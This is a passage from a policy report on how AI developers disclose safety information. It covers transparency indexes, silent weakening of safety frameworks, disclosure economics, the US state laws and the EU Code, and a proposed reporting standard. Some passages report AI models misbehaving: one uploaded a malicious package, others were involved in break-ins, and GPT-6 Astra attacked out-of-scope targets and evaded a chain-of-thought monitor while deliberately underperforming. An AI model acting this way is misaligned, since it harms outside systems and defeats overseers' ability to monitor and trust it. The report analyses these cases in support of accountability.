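The list of companies changed too. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the other nine averaged about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This probably lowered scores, because companies often disclose information for the first time in these reports, as they did in 2024 on an average of 16.6 indicators.

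Some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had reported a year earlier. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The index is good evidence that companies disclosed little in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how much less they disclosed than before.

Training data was the weakest area. Companies averaged 15% on the indicators for the data's size, makeup and availability, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't correct any company's capability scores for that overlap.

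Companies were also much more willing to publish good news. Twelve of the 13 published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help sell a model, while publishing risks could make a lawsuit more likely.

Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A company's customers may matter more than whether it publishes weights. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, and as a group they were considerably more transparent than companies that serve mainly consumers or both consumers and businesses. A business buyer can ask for documents before signing a contract, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

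Mistral objects to rankings of this kind. In response to the Future of Life Institute's index, it told Axios that businesses using open-weight models can build in their own safety controls, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Both points are fair, but a business can't choose the right controls without knowing what the developer found.

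### Changes to the promises themselves

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. The institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this kind of change a reader could learn about from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would happen as a result. Zhu then checked whether a person reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed,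 and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with such an account and contained 392 material changes. The accounts gave no hint of 118 of them, or 30%. For another 134, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not the specific change or its direction. Counting both groups as silent gives the stricter figure:

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The table shows the other eight.

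| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
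| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included.

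Developers stayed silent more often when they weakened a commitment than when they strengthened one. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had tied one threshold to a substantial acceleration in AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate, such as a doubling. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to test, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

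The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and they often classified announced and partly announced changes differently. Counting by section of a framework instead of by commitment lowers the strict figure from 64% to 49%. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is more convincing because it appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although it was tiny in at least one. None of this proves that anyone meant to hide a change. The people writing an announcement may describe the parts they worked on or care about most.

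Anthropic has shown that a better method is practical by publishing marked-up copies that show every edit for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

### When silence pays

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when sellers reveal what they know about quality. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) found that hiding bad news doesn't work in ideal conditions. Suppose each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. It can stay silent or publish its result for free, and customers can verify whatever it publishes. Customers value a model according to how safe they expect it to be.

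Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers know this but not each developer's score. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume each one had the average score, 50. Any developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Customers would infer that the developers still silent were between 0 and 50 and would assume 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, called unraveling, continues until customers assume that any silent developer has a score of zero.

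A cost of publishing stops the unraveling early. Suppose it costs the equivalent of 10 points in staff time, a delayed launch or legal risk, and let t be the safety level at which a developer gains equally from publishing and staying silent. If everyone below t is silent, customers value a silent model at t/2. Publishing is worth t − 10, so

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

Developers below 20 stay silent, and customers value their models at 10. More generally, if the cost is c, developers below 2c stay silent, so a cost of 25 would silence half of all developers.

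Developers may publish reports late partly because finishing one before launch could delay the product, while finishing it afterwards probably takes little more than staff time. Saying that a report is "forthcoming" may also keep customers from assuming the worst in the meantime.

Dye (1985) found that silence can survive even when publishing is free, if customers don't know whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose only half of developers have test results. In a group of 100, 50 have nothing to publish, and their average safety is 50. Of the other 50, t/2 have results below the threshold t, and their average safety is also t/2. Customers can't tell these two silent groups apart, so they value a silent model at the average for both. A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same value either way:

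t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives t ≈ 41. A developer whose model scores 30 in its tests can therefore stay silent, and customers will value the model at about 41.

Readers can't easily tell a developer that is withholding bad results from one that has no results, so each developer that skips testing makes it a little safer for others to withhold theirs. If 90% of developers had results, the threshold would fall to about 24, and if only 10% had them, it would rise to about 49.

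In this simple model, a developer still does best by testing in secret, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. That changes if a bad result could come out through a leak, a lawsuit or a legal duty to report it. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to leak and can truthfully say it knows of no problem. A rule that punishes developers for risks they knew about, without requiring them to test for those risks, could therefore discourage testing.

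Release reports fall well short of the model's assumptions. Customers can't verify most results for a closed model, and since a report contains many results, a developer can publish the flattering ones and omit the rest. Many customers may also care more about capability and price than about safety, which would give even a very safe developer little reason to publish. The transparency index is consistent with such weak incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

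### Voluntary norms and their critics

Companies have still voluntarily published much more than this theory would suggest. No law required Anthropic to write a 319-page card for Fable 5, and its marked-up framework revisions go beyond what either California or the EU requires. Voluntary reports can also cover a new problem as soon as a company discovers it. The White House's 2023 list covers bias, dangerous capabilities and attempts to break the model, but not evaluation awareness or accidental training on a model's chain of thought. A law that copied the list would not have required companies to report on those last two subjects, which are among the most informative in recent reports.

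A company can also publish first where others hold back. In November 2026, OpenAI released a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that included evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, wrote that platforms had relied on a handful of opaque systems whose makers were reluctant to move first. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, also led the original model card proposal. The card gives other companies an example to copy, though it is too early to know whether they will.

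xAI's improvement is harder to credit to voluntary norms. The company went from no card for Grok 4 to an extensive one for Grok 4.6, but California's transparency law took effect between the two releases. After the delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bankston argued that companies' failure to keep their own promises was a reason for lawmakers to set requirements. The companies had agreed to something close to this in 2023, since the White House text of their commitments describes them as a first step toward binding obligations.

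People who have worked at the companies are especially useful witnesses because they may know whether a silent developer has evidence, which customers in Dye's model don't know. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026).

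Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because few people were better placed to know what OpenAI's reports included and left out. But calling the culture "broken" doesn't identify a missing test or a misleading result, and readers can't check OpenAI's general assurance either.

OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card, saying that it used the same underlying model as o3 and referring readers to the o3 card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it "should just say that", in a comment quoted by a reader of *the current sota model was released without safety evals*. OpenAI could have shown whether it was withholding results or had none by stating in one sentence which tests it ran on o3-pro itself.

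## What the law now requires developers to publish

US state laws are starting to require the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. The EU asks for a far more detailed safety report, but it goes to a regulator, and the public gets a short version at most.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three state laws in force as of early December 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53. New York's governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes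 effect the same day. It is the first state law to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, a delay that Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period.

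| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report on risks | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and safety report, where necessary |
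| What only regulators get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full safety report, incident reports and further technical details on request |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same | Only what national security law requires, in the regulator's copy |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Independent testing, with exceptions |
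| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

### Who has to report

Under the state laws, all the computing power a developer uses to train a model counts toward the threshold, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a few basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only those with enough revenue must also summarize their risk assessments.

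The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, which makes a large difference in practice. A common estimate of the computing power used in pretraining is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU threshold but only 12% of the American one, so a capable model from an efficient developer could escape the state laws entirely.

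The EU's threshold, by contrast, may cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

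Outsiders often can't tell whether the state laws cover a model, because developers rarely disclose training compute and SB 53 doesn't require them to. OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A company could give the same reason today and cite a legal definition, and readers would have no way to check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions, and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

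### What the public can read

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait too long. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The report's contributors know the subject well, but not all are detached from it. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and another the California office that receives incident reports.

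Under SB 53, a large developer's report must summarize four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework

The developer has to publish this before or at the same time as it releases the model, and can do so in a system card. This fixes the main weakness of the voluntary commitments, which set no deadline. If Google published a model's card three weeks late today, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the model "experimental" would probably not excuse the delay. The law makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that fits giving access to an outside tester much better than offering the model on a public website.

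Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and follow them. When they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That could reduce the silent revisions that Zhu found, but SB 53 doesn't require a list of changes, so a company might still justify a long revision in general terms.

The biggest limit of SB 53 is its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only when the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a developer to report that its model got worse at responding to suicidal users, which Anthropic did voluntarily for Mythos 5. Refusals, factual errors and bias are mostly outside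 the law too.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and reports required by New York and California as identical. The wording differs slightly, as New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. A more important difference is that New York's new oversight office can write rules, which may let it specify what a proper summary contains.

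Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that people can check claims about models more easily. This would help outsiders collect results from many reports, but the results would be comparable only if the companies had run similar tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer them in all three.

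### What only regulators see

A company that follows the EU Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model on the market. The company can get up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

For the regulator, this report would largely fill the three gaps that Reed and colleagues singled out in published reports. The company must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. It must also compare scores with human baselines where they apply, supply the system prompt, and describe the training method and data in general terms.

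The Code also requires a company to update its Model Report if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. Reports on its most capable models must be updated at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic describes break-ins in separate posts and does not revise the original cards, which would not satisfy the AI Office if an incident undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risks.

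The public gets much less, because companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and protections, and can omit sensitive commercial information. Companies don't have to publish one at all if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Under a separate chapter, companies provide technical documentation about the model to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model, but the Code only recommends publishing it.

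The EU requires developers to publish one document, a summary of training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists this among the duties that the AI Office now enforces. The summary covers what data went into a model, so it contains little about safety training or testing.

The state laws also keep some information private. Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records laws. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others, so Anthropic's public account of its unreleased Model 2 went beyond what the law requires.

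### Incidents that fall outside the law

Most of the accidents that developers admitted in 2026 probably don't count as "critical safety incidents" under the state laws. The definition requires death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the incident affected 15 systems, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report it to California or the public.

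The Code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". Anthropic identified its three July incidents on July 24 and made them public on July 30. If they counted as such breaches, a company following the Code would have had to report them to the AI Office by July 29, but the Code wouldn't have required it to tell the public.

The EU was also slow to learn about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act as a member, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Singer and colleagues likewise want California to ensure that governments receive enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to count any unauthorized entry into an outside system as a serious incident,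 whether or not anyone was hurt.

California must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents starting in January 2027. The information in it will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a system card.

### Redactions, audits and penalties

The California and New York laws let developers decide what to redact. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was justified.

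Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they published. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company can require the auditor to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

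These audits check whether the company complied with the law, not whether a model is safe. Because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to follow their own frameworks, an auditor needs to do more than confirm that the right documents are online. The law doesn't specify any of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, so audits could vary a lot in depth.

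The EU Code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test the model itself, unless it is about as safe as an existing model or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that these evaluators should get access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest protections. That is much more access than most outside testers reported having in 2026. The exception for failed searches could become important because capable testers are already short of staff.

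The EU's penalties are also far larger. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the state laws' threshold for a large developer, a $1 million state fine is 0.2% of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same fine is 0.005%, while an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the state penalties, and New York also rules out private lawsuits.

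SB 53's whistleblower protections may deter violations more than its fines do. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company can't retaliate. A developer that hides a bad result therefore risks being reported by anyone on the team that produced it.

### Early evidence of compliance

The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra shows how little SB 53 requires of a company that already publishes a lot. OpenAI described its biology and cyber assessments, gave scores and risk ratings, reported what the security company Irregular found, and explained the safeguards it had added. These disclosures cover all four items SB 53 lists for large developers.

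But a much shorter text might cover them too. A company could write that it had assessed biological and cyber risks, that the model rated High on one and Critical on the other, that one outside firm had run tests, and that the company had added the safeguards its framework required. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a summary. Under a literal reading, those 40 or so words could replace most of a 28,000-word card.

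The Midas Project's complaint that the cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra lack risk tiers concerns a different part of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI says it complied. The dispute is partly about whether the May 2026 document that promised the tiers is part of OpenAI's legally binding framework. If it is, the case against OpenAI looks fairly strong, because readers can check whether the cards include the tiers. The complaint is still a watchdog's allegation, not a finding by the attorney general.

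The ban on false or misleading statements would be harder to use, because it exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low before it knew about the model's January break-in, and the exemption would probably protect that rating. The exemption is sensible, since punishing honest mistakes would encourage companies to write less, but it also means the ban can't make up for a weak search for problems.

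In Europe, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This suggests that the office intends to use those powers, but the requests don't by themselves make any information public.

### Washington and Beijing

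The US federal government has focused more on getting access to models than on getting developers to publish reports about them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is now licensing in effect, since the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. In November, the administration was declining to disclose details of the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what result would delay a release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026)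 describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

China also relies mainly on private filings. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. The regulator publishes lists of approved services, but not the assessments behind them. The process mainly covers issues such as banned content, discrimination and personal data. Outsiders can therefore learn that a service went through the process, but very little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

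### Whether required summaries add anything

SB 53 gives the companies that already publish the most a deadline and a penalty for misleading readers, but it requires almost no new information from them. The law matters more for companies that used to publish little. The California Legislature justified it by finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card but published an extensive one for Grok 4.6. That improvement fits the law's aim, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused it.

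The law also makes silence harder to excuse. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company can hide a bad result because customers think it may not have run the test. A large developer in California now has to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it and summarize the results. If it says it had no results to report, it comes close to admitting a violation. This applies only to the risks and tests in the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework can still withhold a lot.

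Developers can also come to treat the legal minimum as a target. A company under pressure to cut costs could replace a 200-page card with a short summary and still comply, because the state laws only encourage it to publish more. Competition for business customers and researchers may prevent this.

The EU could make far more information public without requiring companies to do much more testing or writing, because a developer that follows the Code has already written down its test methods, human baselines and reasons for going ahead. The developer would still need to remove details that could help attackers, but those details rarely include the scores or the conditions that would change its decision.

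## What a minimum standard should contain

Developers already have most of the facts an outsider would need, so a minimum standard could be a short list of things to publish. Existing proposals cover the reporting of individual tests well. They include much less about training, accidents and the decision to release a model, the subjects outsiders are least able to investigate.

### What existing proposals ask for

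*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who called the lack of a standard reporting framework one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability. Several organisations have since proposed such frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by who should see it. The public would get the research question, the models tested, human scores, the main findings, the study's limits and one example question without its dangerous details. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, would also get full threat scenarios and detailed methods. Biology training data, private test sets and a model's specific weaknesses would stay with the few parties responsible for managing the risk. The Forum put elicitation in the middle tier, although it acknowledges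 that many experts want developers to publish it.

In some of the Forum's tiers, how much researchers publish depends on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may decide to publish little more than its overall risk level. This is sound for security, but it would leave readers knowing least about the most dangerous models. A developer could keep the dangerous content private and still publish the score, the human baseline and the threshold.

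*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people who run a test and the terms they work under. It asks reports to state who the testers are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. No report explained what would make its findings out of date. A report that says nobody reviewed it, and explains why, gets full marks for that item, a rule that would be especially useful in a minimum standard.

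*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

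In a comparison of 180 pairings, the developers' own results included none of the basic settings. This may partly reflect how the tool collects its data, because *DeepSeek-V4* does give the temperature, the length of text the model could handle and a limit of 500 steps for agent tasks.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), has the shortest list of what to disclose. It says evaluators should give the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. For example, a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. ISED recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods of attack and questions that could leak into training data.

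All four proposals are about evaluations. None would have a developer describe its safety training, disclose training accidents, add later incidents to the original report or explain why it released the model.

### Twelve items

The list below combines the best parts of these proposals with the subjects they omit. It separates what everyone should be able to read from what only a regulator or auditor needs.

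| Item | Public | Regulator or auditor only | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact version | Version, settings and active safeguards for each test, and any changes before release | Saved copies of the tested versions | Outside testers, auditors |
| 2. Safety training | Amount and kinds of data, type of grader, effect on scores, and any training on cases like the published tests | The data and grading instructions | Auditors |
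| 3. Test method | Number of questions and attempts, treatment of refusals, uncertainty, human baseline, general approach to elicitation, and one redacted question | Full questions and elicitation details | Outside testers |
| 4. Threshold | The result that would have changed the verdict | A dated copy, filed before testing | Whoever holds the copy |
| 5. Comparison with the previous model | Results of every repeated safety test, regressions first | Nothing further | Users, outside testers |
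| 6. Training accidents | Errors that could affect safety or monitoring, and their extent | Training logs | Auditors |
| 7. Incidents and updates | Dated notes in the original report | Prompt notice, including flaws the developer has not fixed | Victims, regulators |
| 8. Outside testing | Testers' names, dates, access, payment and right to publish | Findings too sensitive to publish | The testers |
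| 9. Internal deployment | Date of first broad use, and the tests finished by then | Risks from models that the developer never releases | Auditors, employees |
| 10. Gaps | Risks, languages and versions not tested, records not searched, and the reasons | Nothing further | Auditors, and readers in part |
| 11. Release decision | Who decided, the main reasons, and the subject of any serious disagreement | Internal records and dissenters' names | Auditors, employees |
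| 12. Expiry | Changes or findings that would require a new assessment | Nothing further | Anyone who follows the model |

Each item responds to a gap in a real report. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly after testing it and did not say so in the model card. Settings can matter as much as versions, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports results across a range of reasoning effort levels. A model can also gain abilities without changing its name, and rules proposed by Anthropic would require new documentation when a company adds a substantial capability to an existing model.

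For safety training, the most important fact to report is whether the developer trained on cases like the ones in its tests. Readers who don't know this can't interpret results such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate. The disclosure takes very little space. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card says that OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after training had finished, and that half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data.

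The items on method and thresholds would fill the three gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports. Each threshold needs the date it was set, because a developer that picks a threshold after seeing the score can always put it slightly above that score. Reuel and colleagues' tool has a field for a link to a plan filed before testing, and that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

The Astra card shows why regressions should come first. Its opening summary reports better robustness and alignment before it gives the main regression, in the fifth of seven points. That regression is that people can learn less about Astra's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, and it is large. When users told Astra to follow a rule about how it wrote its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test,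 OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. These results affect how much a reader should trust any finding that depends on Astra's written reasoning.

The standard should include separate items for accidents and incidents because ordinary testing may never reveal them. Noting them in the original report would also save readers from searching for separate posts, like Anthropic's on the Opus 4.6 break-in.

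Readers need to know the terms of outside testing to weigh results that seem to conflict. OpenAI observed no attacks by Astra on the forbidden systems in its own test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulated hacking exercises, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access and in two of 500 where they ruled out such access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and found a low rate of misbehaviour. It does not consider this substantial evidence in either direction, because the time was short and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

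The remaining items mostly concern what happened inside the company. OpenAI, for example, deployed GPT-5.5 widely to its own staff before external tests of it had finished. A list of gaps would let readers distinguish a test the developer never ran from a result it withheld. Publishing what staff disagreed about would show where the evidence was weakest, and keeping dissenters' names private would make it easier for staff to object. An expiry condition would tell readers when to stop relying on an assessment, such as Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

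### Two reports against the list

The table applies the list to the Astra card and the DeepSeek-V4 paper. The Astra ratings cover the card's sections on training, internal deployment, behaviour, robustness, alignment, monitoring and biology. The DeepSeek-V4 ratings cover the paper's chapters on data, training, evaluation and limitations.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | DeepSeek-V4 (open-weight) |
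|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact version | Partly: notes when safeguards were off, but Apollo tested a "near-final" version | Met: separate scores for each model and reasoning mode, and anyone can keep a copy |
| 2. Safety training | Partly: no amounts of data, but explains how some tests relate to training | Absent |
| 3. Test method | Partly: human baselines for biology, but vague on elicitation | Absent for safety, detailed for capabilities |
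| 4. Threshold | Partly: thresholds for biology tests, but no rule for combining them | Absent |
| 5. Comparison with the previous model | Partly: many comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, but regressions do not come first | Absent for safety, detailed for capabilities |
| 6. Training accidents | Partly: "fairly confident" that there was no significant grading of the chain of thought, without describing the check | Absent for safety, though it reports unstable training |
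| 7. Incidents and updates | Met: six dated changes in September, and changes made after the Hugging Face break-in | Absent |
| 8. Outside testing | Partly: Apollo's time and access, but not payment or publishing rights | Absent |
| 9. Internal deployment | Partly: tests and controls, but no dates | Absent, apart from a staff survey |
| 10. Gaps | Partly: limits beside individual tests, but no full list | Absent |
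| 11. Release decision | Partly: reasons, but no named decision-maker or account of dissent | Absent |
| 12. Expiry | Absent | Absent |

Astra's card meets one item, partly meets ten and lacks one. The DeepSeek-V4 paper meets one and has nothing relevant to safety on the other eleven.

OpenAI could fill many of its gaps with a few sentences. For example, it says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. Stating that limit would largely meet the item on expiry. Even the item that Astra meets has a weakness, since one of the six changes removed a chart to reduce confusion. Developers should keep old versions of their reports online so that readers can see what was removed.

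DeepSeek clearly knows how to document a model. It describes sudden jumps in prediction error during training, explains two fixes and admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work. It also explains that some rivals' scores are missing from a table because their services were too busy to respond. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek staff who had used V4-Pro for coding, 91% said it was ready to be their main coding model or leaned that way. The chapters containing these details don't mention any safeguards or safety tests that came before this internal use. DeepSeek calls V4 a preview, so a fuller report may follow, but anyone can already download the model.

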